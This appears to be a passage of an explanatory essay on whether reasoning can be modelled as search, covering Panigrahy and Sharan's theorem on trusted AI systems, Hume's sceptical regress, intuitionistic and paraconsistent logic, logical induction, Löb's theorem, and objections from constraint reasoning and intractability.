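- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain by answering "don't know".
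- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system that is accurate and trusted can reason at human level. A theory of search would call an accurate system sound. Trust is only an assumption, so people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. The third property, human-level reasoning, is so demanding that perhaps no individual person has it, since every mathematician fails to solve some problems that another can.

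The main proof is about checking whether programs halt. Panigrahy and Sharan call a program well-behaved if it halts on every input. Let A be an AI system that examines a program and answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". They construct a program, here called R, whose input has two parts, a program P and a record T. T is supposed to list every step that A took when it examined P. R does the following:

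1. It checks that T is a genuine record of A examining P. If not, R halts.
2. It checks whether A's answer in T was "well-behaved". If not, R halts.
3. Otherwise, it runs P on the input (P, T) and returns an output different from the one P gives.

The theorem follows from two lemmas. The first is that if A is accurate, R is well-behaved. Checking a record always ends, so R could run forever only in step 3, while running P. But R runs P only if A has answered that P is well-behaved, and an accurate A would be right about that.

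The second lemma is that A can never answer "well-behaved" for R. Suppose it did, and let T be the record of that examination. When R is given the input (R, T), the record is genuine and A's answer was "well-behaved", so R must run itself on that same input and return something different from its own output, which no program can do.

Panigrahy and Sharan state this lemma without assuming that A is accurate, but the proof needs the assumption. A system that answered "well-behaved" for every program would give that answer for R too. R would then start new copies of itself forever without producing an output, so there would be no contradiction. The theorem is unaffected, since it concerns only accurate systems.

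People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they can use the first lemma to prove in a few lines that R is well-behaved. A cannot give that answer, even by chance, so it doesn't reason at human level. Engineers could build a new system that gives the right answer about R, but it would fail on a new version of R based on that system.

The same difficulty arises in finite searches. Panigrahy and Sharan consider, among other problems, whether any path leads from one point of a graph to another. For any accurate, trusted system and any size of graph, they construct a graph with no such path. The system must run for almost as many steps as the size of the graph before it can answer, but people who trust it can give a short proof that no path exists. With a trillion points, the system would have to answer "don't know" unless it had time for roughly a trillion steps.

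### Systems that are sometimes wrong

Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the requirement of accuracy. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" or "does not halt" with some probability, the real probability of that outcome is within 0.25 of that figure. An ordinary program either halts or doesn't, so a calibrated system may be wrong about it on up to a quarter of its runs. It may not give the same wrong answer every time, so the definition allows random errors but not serious systematic ones.

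The troublesome program now runs the system repeatedly on the program's own code, to test whether the system answers "halts" more or less than half the time. If the result is more than half, the program runs forever, and if it is less, the program halts. The comparison is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time.

| How often the system answers "halts" | The program's chance of halting |
|---|---|
| 70% | At most 1% |
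| 50% | At most 10%, because the comparison rarely ends |
| 30% | At least 99% |
| Never | At least 99% |

The first three rows break the calibration rule, and so would any other figure above zero. A calibrated system that always finishes its work can therefore never answer "halts", even though the program almost certainly does halt. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must always abstain. Their definition would also let it answer "does not halt" about a quarter of the time, but that answer would be wrong.

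This result fits real reasoners better than the theorem about accuracy does, but it still leaves out much of human reasoning. Someone who always gives the same wrong answer about a certain kind of program is not calibrated in this sense. The theorem doesn't limit a machine with equally persistent faults, except that people should not trust it to be accurate or calibrated.

### What the human proof depends on

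Panigrahy and Sharan's result concerns a few specially constructed problems, though they think a general-purpose system might encounter programs that refer to it. Unlike Lucas, they do not claim that people can outdo every machine. They acknowledge that human reasoning is error-prone and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

The advantage in these problems comes from looking at a reasoner from outside, which machines can do too. If a program accurately simulates Anna, and she never gives a wrong answer, she can't choose the true statement about D. An AI system that trusts her can work out that D runs forever, because she would be wrong if she gave either definite answer and so gives neither.

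The people who trust A also prove less than they seem to, because their few lines show only that if A is accurate, then R is well-behaved. The theorem does not prevent A from proving this conditional itself. People go further than A by assuming that it is accurate, and Panigrahy and Sharan allow this assumption to rest on tests, theory or both. The result therefore has the same gap as Lucas's argument, since it relies on A being accurate just as Lucas relied on knowing that the machine was consistent.

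Suppose A has passed years of tests but has one undiscovered fault: it answers "well-behaved" for a program L that runs forever on every input. Its users trust it, so they follow the short proof and announce that R always halts. Someone then gives R the program L and the genuine record of A's examination. R checks the record, finds the answer "well-behaved", starts to run L and never halts. Every step of the users' proof was valid, but they were wrong to trust A, and their conclusion is false.

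## What if human logic itself is mistaken?

Someone who doubts human logic may mean one of three things. People may misapply good rules. They may accept an invalid rule, which can lead to errors even when they apply it carefully. Or their rules may all be valid, but nobody can justify them without relying on them. These doubts need different answers, and only the second implies that everyone keeps making the same mistake.

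### Checking the check

The Scottish philosopher David Hume turned the first doubt into an argument against all belief. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he accepts that the rules of mathematics are certain but argues that people make mistakes in applying them, so they should consider their past record. He notes that merchants lay out their accounts to guard against slips, and that a mathematician becomes surer of a proof each time she goes over it or a friend approves it.

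Hume then asked how well people judge their own record. That judgement may also be wrong, which adds a new doubt, and assessing that judgement adds another. He thought that an endless series of these doubts must leave no confidence at all, however little each one takes away.

The philosopher Millican (2018) tests this on an example in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*. Suppose I have solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if my answer is wrong. I have solved such equations correctly 95 per cent of the time, so I should be willing to pay $50 for insurance against a mistake. Hume would then have me ask how reliable the 95 per cent figure is, and then how reliable my answer to that question is.

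What happens to my confidence depends on the kind of doubt that each check adds. Millican points out that "nothing" on Hume's scale means indifference, which is 50 per cent on the usual scale. The table compares three possibilities:

- Constant doubt: each check adds a 10 per cent chance that the assessment before it was worthless, which would leave me at 50 per cent.
- Shrinking doubt: this chance starts at 10 per cent and halves with each further check.
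- Balanced doubt: the estimate may be wrong, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

| Number of checks | Constant doubt | Shrinking doubt | Balanced doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 76.6% | 86.8% | 95% |
| 20 | 55.5% | 86.6% | 95% |
| No limit | 50% | 86.6% | 95% |

Only constant doubt leads to Hume's conclusion. If the doubt shrinks, the reductions go on forever but never total more than 8.4 points. Balanced doubt causes no reduction. For example, if my true reliability is equally likely to be 92 or 98 per cent, my chance of being right this time is still 95 per cent.

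Millican suggests that Hume may have been thinking of a message that becomes less trustworthy each time one person passes it to another. But a check can also bring new evidence. If I check my records and find that I was right 97 per cent of the time, I should become more confident. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, had already objected that a favourable check strengthens the first judgement.

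Millican's main objection is that nobody is rationally obliged to keep checking. A further check is useful only if we can learn something from it. If my past estimates of my own reliability had usually been 3 points too high, I should lower this one from 95 to 92 per cent and pay more for insurance, but I would have no reason to change my solution. Hardly anyone has a record of how well they judge their estimates of their own reliability, so the next check would have no evidence to use.

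Hume did not expect his argument to convince anyone. He thought people can't help forming beliefs, and the later checks are too strained to affect those beliefs. Other philosophers have criticized the argument harshly. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove, who called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius".

The first doubt therefore implies that people make reasoning errors at some rate, which they can reduce with independent checks. They can also test their reasoning without assuming that it is reliable. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who does several proofs in her head and finds that they all reach conclusions she already knew were true. She can reasonably infer that she is good at that kind of proof.

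### A rule that might be wrong

The same test can expose an invalid rule if the rule sometimes leads to a conclusion that people can see is false, as reversing a conditional soon does. A rule that went wrong only where nobody could check the result would be much harder to catch.

Some mathematicians believe that the law of excluded middle is such a rule. It states that for every statement, either the statement or its negation is true. From 1908 the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer argued that people had learned this law from finite collections, where they can check every case, and were not justified in extending it to infinite ones. Intuitionistic logic, which grew out of his work, omits the law.

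A short proof shows what is at stake. An irrational number is one that is not a fraction of two whole numbers, such as √2. The task is to show that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational:

1. The number √2<sup>√2</sup> is either rational or irrational.
2. If it is rational, it is the example.
3. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2. The result is √2<sup>2</sup>, which is 2, so this is the example.

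Step 1 uses excluded middle. The proof shows that one of two candidates must work but not which one. Brouwer would not have accepted it, because he thought that nobody may claim that something exists without a method for finding it. (A harder proof shows that √2<sup>√2</sup> is irrational, so the second candidate is the right one.)

The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that no statement, including the laws of logic, is immune to revision. In his view, beliefs are tested against experience together, and when they conflict with it, people can choose which to give up. He cited a proposal to drop the law of excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics. Quine was cautious about such changes because changing logic disturbs almost every other belief. He later argued that people who deny a basic law of logic have merely changed the meaning of words such as "not".

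The philosopher Graham Priest rejects a different rule, called explosion, which says that a contradiction implies every statement. He has to reject it because he thinks some contradictions are true. For example, if the sentence "This sentence is false" is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. Priest concludes that it is both. He also points out that logic has changed before. Nine of the 24 traditional forms of valid syllogism are invalid in modern logic unless one adds a premise that some group has members.

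The British philosopher Timothy Williamson defends classical logic by the standards scientists use to compare theories. He argues that it is simple and strong and that mathematics has relied on it with great success. A weaker logic would make explanations harder in every subject that uses mathematics. He would rather revise the assumptions about truth that lead to the paradox than revise a logic that works so well elsewhere.

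Williamson's argument is a good reason to keep using classical logic, but it does not prove that every classical rule is valid. The success of mathematics is better evidence for rules that people have tested against calculations than for rules about infinite collections, which can rarely be tested this way.

### Which theorems about search would survive?

The theorems about ideal search differ in how much they would lose under a rival logic.

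| Result | Without excluded middle | Without explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Levin's time bound | It stands | It stands if counting steps involves no contradictions |
| Hutter's proof search | It can use the same programs, though some proofs may be longer | One contradiction no longer lets in every program, but some ordinary proofs are lost |
| AIXI's choice of the best action | It fails as stated | It stands if the mathematics of probability involves no contradictions |

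Levin's bound is the safest because it rests on counting the steps of programs. A finite calculation settles whether 7 times 13 is 91, and Brouwer accepted excluded middle in such cases. He would object to the claim that Levin's search must either find a solution or run forever, because no method can settle in every case which of the two will happen.

Hutter's algorithm looks for proofs that a program gives the right output within a stated time. In 1978 Harvey Friedman gave a short proof that if classical arithmetic proves that a program halts on every input, intuitionistic arithmetic proves it too. The statements Hutter's algorithm must prove can take this form, so with the usual axioms of arithmetic the algorithm would eventually find the same programs under either logic. A longer proof would increase the enormous constant in its time bound.

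Excluded middle can't introduce a contradiction into arithmetic either. Gödel showed in 1933 that if intuitionistic arithmetic is consistent, so is classical arithmetic. An intuitionist may think some classical theorems are unjustified, but she has no reason to fear that they contradict one another.

AIXI is more vulnerable because it has to choose the action with the highest expected reward. Classical mathematics guarantees that for any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Intuitionists don't accept this in general, because two numbers may agree to every decimal place calculated so far without a proof that they are equal. Without that guarantee, there may be no action that anyone can correctly call the best.

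Priest's logic gives up the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B, which is the last step in the derivation of explosion. People often use this inference, for instance when they eliminate suspects. Priest allows it wherever there are no contradictions, so most ordinary proofs can stay, but they then depend on assuming consistency. His logic protects Hutter's search from the worst effect of a contradiction, though a false axiom could still put a bad program on the list.

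All these logics agree about finite calculations. If people were wrong about those too, even a tester that multiplies two numbers would be untrustworthy, and changing the rules for infinite collections would not help.

### Giving reasons for a rule

The third doubt is the subject of a dialogue that the logician and children's author Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a simple argument about a triangle:

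- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

In *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles has to add that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. By the end, Achilles has written down 1,001 steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

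Achilles's mistake is to keep adding premises when the Tortoise needs to make an inference. In a search, the premises are part of the state, and the rules are operators that change the state. The list in the divisibility example could grow only when the generator applied a rule to it, no matter how many statements it already contained. Every reasoner therefore has to follow some rule without first accepting a statement that the rule is valid.

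But this doesn't settle which rules to follow. Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that attempts to justify deduction face problems like those that philosophers had long recognised for induction, which is reasoning from past cases to new ones. She compared two rules:

| | Modus ponens | "Modus morons" |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | From A and "if A then B", infer B | From B and "if A then B", infer A |
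| Suppose | A and "if A then B" are true | B and "if A then B" are true |
| What "if" means | If A and "if A then B" are true, B is true | If A and "if A then B" are true, B is true |
| Conclusion | So B is true | So A is true |
| Rule used in the last step | Modus ponens | Modus morons |

Modus ponens is the most familiar rule in logic, and modus morons is the mistake of reversing a conditional. The argument for each rule uses the rule itself. If that is acceptable for modus ponens, it is hard to say why it isn't for modus morons.

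*Deviant Rules*, a chapter on Haack's paper, answers her challenge with methods from natural deduction, a way of writing proofs that gives each logical word its own rules. There is also a simple, good reason to reject modus morons. Unlike modus ponens, it lets someone who knows one true statement B infer any statement A, because in classical logic "if A then B" is true whenever B is true, whatever A is. A search that relied on modus morons would therefore accept every candidate. This does not prove that modus ponens is valid.

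Nelson Goodman proposed in 1955 that people justify rules and particular inferences by adjusting each to fit the other. They drop a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and drop an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls later named the result reflective equilibrium. The method is circular, as Goodman admitted. It can expose some mistakes, but not one that fits everything else people accept, such as a gambler's trust in a run of red.

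Others reply that people are entitled to trust basic rules of logic without evidence. Crispin Wright argued in 2004 that every inquiry has to take something for granted, so it is reasonable to rely on those assumptions unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. This explains why people may use basic rules before justifying them, but it gives them no evidence that the rules are valid.

A stronger version holds that using modus ponens is part of understanding the word "if". But competent speakers have disputed even this rule. Before the American presidential election of 1980, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee considered this argument:

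1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. Therefore, if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

The premises seemed true, but anyone who had seen the polls would have expected Carter to win if Reagan didn't. Many philosophers think modus ponens is sound and the word "if" is misleading here. But McGee clearly understood the word, so understanding it does not require accepting every use of the rule.

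*On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) tries to justify both kinds of reasoning without circularity. A deductive argument justifies induction as a means to one goal, and an inductive argument justifies deduction as a means to a different goal. Because the goals differ, neither justification is circular. The paper does not claim to justify both together, so it does not help someone who doubts both at once.

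No reply would persuade a person who refused to use any rule until someone had justified it. But the lack of a non-circular justification is not evidence that any rule is invalid. We also can't use it to estimate how often people reason incorrectly, so it can't support the claim that human reasoning is an unreliable search.

### Using logic to argue against logic

An argument that human logic is unreliable itself uses human logic. A critic can say that if the argument is good, human logic can produce good arguments, and if it is bad, nobody has to accept it.

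Hume knew this reply and rejected it. He argued that the sceptic starts by accepting reason's current authority and uses it to show that reason deserves less. As reason loses authority, so does the sceptic's argument, until neither has any left. Hume is right that one can assume a premise in order to refute it, as mathematicians do in proofs by contradiction. But his conclusion that both would lose all authority depends on the regress, which fails.

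A more modest argument against one's own logic can succeed in part. Suppose that I think there is a 90 per cent chance that my reasoning about a certain kind of question is good, which means that it reaches the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Otherwise it is worthless and right only half the time. I then work through an argument which concludes that it is worthless. Good reasoning would lead me to this false conclusion 5 per cent of the time, and worthless reasoning would lead me to it 50 per cent of the time. The odds that my reasoning is good are now

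(0.9 × 0.05) : (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.045 : 0.05

which is a probability of 47 per cent. The argument has greatly reduced my trust in my reasoning without destroying itself or my trust. I have still relied on the rules of probability, so I could not use the same method to doubt everything at once.

Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, points out that even a perfect reasoner might be uncertain that her reasoning is perfect. This is a problem for theories that require ideal agents to follow the laws of probability, because those laws give every logical truth a probability of 1. Suppose a perfect reasoner proves a theorem and then hears from a trustworthy source that she may have taken a drug that causes faulty proofs. It seems reasonable for her to become less sure of the theorem, but doing so would violate the laws of probability.

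In 2013, Joshua Schechter reached the related conclusion that a person may start from a justified belief, make each of a long series of inferences correctly, and still not be justified in believing the result. Her risk of error grows with each step, so she has good reason to doubt the result even when she has made no mistake.

Such doubt is useful only if people know roughly how much to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes an eyewitness who is confident in her identification, then learns that witnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. Suppose that witnesses who claim to be 95 per cent sure are right only 70 per cent of the time. Unless she knows something else that makes her a better or worse witness, she should lower her confidence to about 70 per cent. The general rule is harder to state because she also saw the person herself,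 and according to the encyclopedia, it isn't obvious whether that evidence or the evidence about witnesses' reliability should prevail.

A theory that recommends self-doubt may imply that people should doubt the theory itself. In *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, Christensen replies to critics who call such theories self-defeating. Their objection usually depends on the principle that it is irrational to hold a belief while thinking that the belief is irrational. Christensen thinks there are good reasons to reject that principle. If he is right, someone can follow the theory on a particular question while having some doubt that it is correct.

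Wolpert and Kinney argue that every conclusion in mathematics has some chance of being mistaken, which opens them to the charge of inconsistency when they rely on their own deductions. In a footnote they state that they believe those deductions are correct, as everyone who writes a mathematical paper does. They argue that admitting they could be wrong makes this belief no less legitimate than other authors' belief in their papers. This is a fair answer to the charge, but it doesn't make their reasoning any more likely to be correct, and by their own account readers should leave some room for a mistake in it.

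### A market in mathematical statements

The laws of probability do not allow even ordinary uncertainty about mathematics. They require a reasoner to be as sure of a distant digit of π as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) offers a theory for reasoners who have not had time to work out everything that follows from what they know.

They describe such a reasoner as a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the price of a share on day n is 70 cents, the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 70 per cent on that day. The other parts of the theory are:

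- A deductive process, which publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, on day n it might list every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- Traders, which are strategies for buying and selling shares. A program has to work out each day's strategy in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- Plausible worlds, which are ways of calling every statement true or false that obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agree with the theorems published so far.

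A trader exploits the market if its shares, valued in the plausible worlds, give it limited possible losses but unlimited possible gains. The market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the deductive process has published the theorem, each share is worth $1, so the trader makes 50 cents a day without end. A logical inductor therefore can't leave the price there.

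Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is. If a share in A costs 20 cents and one in B costs 30 cents, ten of each cost $5. At least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. To prevent such profits, the two prices must eventually add up to at least $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce prices that meet this criterion. For any single trader, it is possible to find prices at which the trader doesn't buy or sell. Each day, the program combines a growing number of traders into one and finds prices that leave the combined trader almost nothing to gain. This method requires traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. If a trader could switch suddenly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there might be no price at which it would stop trading.

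Several results follow from the single criterion:

- Every price settles down in the long run, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. They are $1 for theorems and zero for statements that the axioms refute.
- If a fast program can write out a series of theorems, the prices eventually approach $1 without waiting for the proofs, which may be far longer.
- If no fast method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
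- The final price of a statement that the axioms can neither prove nor refute lies strictly between zero and $1.

The second result resembles how the English mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated theorems without proving them. After confirming enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy had reason to believe new ones before anyone proved them.

A logical inductor can make any finite number of mistakes and still meet the criterion. Its prices might be absurd for the first million days, because traders could make only a limited profit in that time. This suits a theory of error-prone reasoning, but it also means that the guarantees don't ensure good prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and acknowledge that it uses its resources inefficiently, may take very long to reach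 good prices and has no way to prioritize useful questions.

The theory also assumes classical logic. If a share in A and a share in "not A" each cost 40 cents, a trader who buys both for 80 cents is sure to get $1, because one of the two statements is true in every plausible world. An intuitionist might not accept that the $1 is guaranteed. The theory therefore covers a reasoner who is unsure what follows from her rules, but not one who is unsure whether the rules are valid.

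If the axioms were inconsistent, any prices at all would meet the criterion. Once the deductive process had produced theorems that contradict each other, no plausible worlds would be left in which to value traders' shares, so no trader could make an unlimited profit.

### What a system can prove about its own proofs

A reasoner who trusts her proofs wants to say that whatever she has proved is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal system can hardly ever prove this about itself. Let F be a consistent formal system of the kind Gödel's theorems cover, and let P be any statement in its language. Löb's theorem states that if F proves the statement "if F proves P, then P", then F also proves P.

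The proof uses a statement L that refers to itself. L is true exactly when "if F proves L, then P" is true. Suppose F proves "if F proves P, then P".

1. If F proves L, it also proves "if F proves L, then P", because that is what L amounts to.
2. If F proves L, it can also prove that it does, because checking a proof is only a calculation. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of P.
3. F can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if F proves L, then F proves P".
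4. By the supposition, F therefore proves "if F proves L, then P". This is equivalent to L, so F proves L.
5. By steps 1 and 2, F proves P.

If a formal system F can prove that any proof it has of Goldbach's conjecture must be right, then by Löb's theorem it can also prove the conjecture. The same holds for any other statement P. When P is the false statement "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent F can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

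This is an obstacle for a machine that rewrites itself after proving that the change is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does. Such a machine might need to justify replacing its proof searcher with a faster one that uses the same axioms. The simplest argument would be that whatever the new searcher proves is true, but the machine can't prove this. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the problem the Löbian obstacle.

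A stronger system can show that a weaker one's proofs are reliable. If designers add to F an axiom that everything F proves is true, the new system can show this for F, but not for proofs that use the new axiom. A machine that relied on this method would have to give each successor weaker axioms than its own. If it started with ten such axioms, added one after another, it would run out after ten replacements.

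Logical induction avoids the obstacle by using probabilities. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list strong trust in its own reasoning as one property of a logical inductor. Roughly, if the inductor conditions today on its giving a statement a probability above 90 per cent on a certain later day, it now gives that statement a probability of at least about 90 per cent. Like the other guarantees, this holds only in the long run.

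The prices can reflect this trust without contradiction because they never have to be exact. Consider a series of statements, one for each day, of the form "my price today is below 80 cents". If the price is clearly below 80 cents, the statement is true and traders will buy it, while if the price is clearly above, the statement is false and they will sell. The prices settle so close to 80 cents that no trader can reliably tell whether they are above or below it.

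A logical inductor's confidence in its axioms is similarly limited. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the axioms are consistent, the inductor eventually assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that they have no proof of a contradiction below a given length, even if that length grows as fast as any program can calculate. But the probability it assigns to there being no such proof of any length is always below 1.

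Mathematicians can also trust their future reasoning fairly well, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, although no formal system can fully prove its own reliability. Löb's theorem does not rule out this trust if they expect 99 in 100 of their proofs to be right, because they then expect some to be wrong.

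## Which limits of the search picture do not come from errors?

Even if people never made a mistake, critics could still object to several claims in the search picture. Some say that much human reasoning involves little or no searching, or that people invent the concepts a search would need before it could start. Others say that the necessary searches would take too long, that nobody could write a program for a mind, or that no intelligence is really general.

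### Reasoning by constraints

An amateur chess player once described how he came from behind to win an online game. He wanted to move a rook so that the bishop behind it would attack the white queen. Most rook moves would have let White escape with a queen check, so he looked for moves that prevented the escape and found three. Near the end he needed a rook move that gave check and kept the queen from defending a certain square, and only one move did both. Each time, he worked out what a good move had to do and then looked for moves that did it, following very few lines of play.

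Constraints like these can remove most of a search. Suppose the task is to find a square number below 1,000 that is divisible by 7 and ends in 6. Someone who tries 1, 2, 3 and so on has to check 196 numbers to find the answer. But a square divisible by 7 must be 49 times another square, which leaves only 49, 196, 441 and 784, and only 196 ends in 6.

The player concluded that human reasoning is not search, at least not the kind that game-playing programs do. If he is right, his conclusion counts against the descriptive claim. It doesn't undermine the ideal claim, because a universal search runs every program, including those that reason by constraints. It doesn't undermine the constructive claim either, since engineers can build constraints into a machine.

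John Wentworth, a researcher in AI safety, holds that people who reason by constraints are still searching. In his example, someone planning a trip to the grocery shop needs a free hour, a shop nearby, petrol in the car and a way to get frozen food home before it melts. If she is busy, she first looks for a free hour and ignores the other constraints. Then she picks the shop nearest to where she will be, and thinks about the frozen food last. Her first step solves a relaxed problem, meaning the original problem with some constraints left out, and the solution guides her search for a complete plan.

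Relaxed problems can also supply heuristics for many different goals. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, so a program can first explore the corridors where that distance is shortest. The same heuristic works for any starting point and any exit.

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as any process that can take any problem from a wide range and return a plan that solves it. Even a huge table of ready-made plans would count. The descriptive claim is then almost empty, because it means only that people can solve many kinds of problems.

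The definition by Nwadike and colleagues excludes more cases, such as remembering that 7 × 8 is 56 or solving 3x + 5 = 20 by a fixed routine. Even theories built on search can allow for such cases. In *The SP Theory of Intelligence*, Wolff (2015) treats computation largely as a search for matching patterns, but suggests that a brain-like version could avoid much of the searching by linking directly to structures it already knows, as a bookmark saves someone from using a search engine.

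By this narrower definition, the chess player did search, since he tested rook moves against his conditions, but he needed to consider only a few moves. In the four-in-a-row game, the model predicted people's moves less well without its look-ahead search. We therefore need experiments to find out how much people search, and the amount probably varies from task to task.

### Changing the problem

A search needs a set of candidates, but people sometimes solve a problem by changing the set. In 1946 the philosopher Max Black asked whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. Each domino covers two neighbouring squares and 62 squares remain, so the number of dominoes is right. Someone who tries one arrangement after another will keep failing without learning whether the next one might work.

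Every domino covers one black square and one white square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The dominoes therefore can't cover the board.

The computer scientist Shmuel Winograd found another proof, which ignores the colours and counts dominoes:

1. The top row has seven squares. Dominoes lying along the row cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must stick down into the second row.
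2. This leaves an odd number of squares to cover in the second row, so an odd number of dominoes must stick down into the third, and so on.
3. An odd number of upright dominoes therefore crosses each of the seven boundaries between rows, which makes the total number of upright dominoes odd.
4. The same argument for columns shows that the number of sideways dominoes is odd too. Two odd numbers add up to an even number, but 31 is odd.

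In 1964 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed the puzzle as a hard test for theorem-proving programs. Many such programs use a rule called resolution. If they work only with McCarthy's original statements about the board, the shortest proof grows exponentially with the board's size. Short proofs exist if the programs can also define new terms.

One reply is that people find new ways of representing a problem by searching for them. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon defended this view in 1990 with experiments on Black's puzzle. Most people started by trying to cover the board and only later looked for a different approach. Noticing what stayed the same in every failed attempt, such as the matching colours of the last two uncovered squares, helped. People also solved the puzzle faster when the squares were labelled "bread" and "butter" than when they were blank,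 presumably because the words suggested pairs.

This reply works well for a puzzle in which the useful concept is already known, but it is less convincing for concepts that nobody has thought of yet. In *general intelligence is not that definite*, Hänni denies that a mathematician proving theorems is a computable approximation of a search through all proofs. The mathematician's thinking consists of many concepts and methods that people have invented, and she keeps adding to them. For example, someone who knows linear algebra well thinks directly in terms of vectors, whereas a beginner has to translate each problem into more familiar terms. Hänni thinks that people are much better at finding and using good ways of thinking than a Jupiter-sized computer running a naive search through programs would be.

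Hänni says that evolution and humanity have already searched a great deal for structures of thinking, and he expects any machine that does impressive mathematics to search for them too. But he argues that this explains very little about the thinker that results, just as we can't tell from the laws of physics which animals will evolve. This is a good reason not to describe people as approximations of the ideal. A machine built as a search could still be intelligent, but knowing its original program would not be enough to understand it.

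The physicist David Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, holds that knowledge grows through conjecture and criticism. People cannot derive explanations from observations, so they guess at them and then look for faults in their guesses. This resembles a generator and a tester, except that criticism can also change the test or the problem. Einstein's theory of gravity, for instance, changed what physicists meant by space and time.

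Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses general relativity to show what AI systems lack. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, he suggested training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at the theory, as Einstein did in 1915. He said that finding the right question is much harder than solving a conjecture.

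Any theory people can write down is a finite string of symbols, so a list of all possible strings already contains it. But almost all the strings are nonsense, and nobody has a mechanical test for a good theory. Levin's search needs a test before it can start, so its guarantee doesn't cover choosing the problem. AIXI uses rewards instead of a test, but someone has to decide what to reward. This need for a test or rewards limits what the ideal theories explain, but it doesn't make their theorems false. Deutsch thinks a computer could be as creative as a person, but that nobody yet knows how to write the program.

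### Searches that take too long

A search with a perfect tester and a complete list of candidates is still useless if it takes too long. Finding the best combination of n items may mean comparing 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. At a billion comparisons a second, this takes about a second for 30 items, 37 years for 60 and 40 trillion years for 100. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no method avoids such rapid growth. They believe, but have not proved, that a large family of problems called NP-hard is intractable.

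The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued in 2008 that theories of the mind have to be consistent with this limit. People have little time and memory, so their minds can't be computing intractable functions. A theory in which people compare every combination is therefore probably wrong, even if it fits their behaviour in small experiments. But a function can be tractable in practice if the number of steps grows rapidly only with something that stays small. If a method takes 2<sup>k</sup> × n steps for n items, and k is 5, then 1,000 items take only 32,000 steps.

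Some psychologists reply that people only behave as if they did the calculation. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues examine this defence in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (2014). It fails if people really give the answers that the theory predicts, because their brains would then have a fast method for solving a problem that has no fast method. It may work if people only come close to those answers, although for some problems even coming close is intractable.

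This objection rules out some descriptive theories but not the whole descriptive claim, because people could be searching selectively and settling for less than the best option. It also suggests that some errors result from intractability.

Intractability may also make the descriptive claim hard to test. Patricia Rich and colleagues argue that psychologists would struggle to infer people's mental processes from their behaviour even with complete, error-free data, according to Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in cognitive science* (2025).

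In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues used intractability to argue against the constructive claim. They presented a theorem that is supposed to show that nobody can create human-like intelligence in a realistic time by training a machine on examples of human behaviour.

Their theorem gives an imaginary engineer very favourable conditions. She can draw examples from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation s with something that a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that behaves suitably a little more often than chance:

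Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| ÷ |B| + ε

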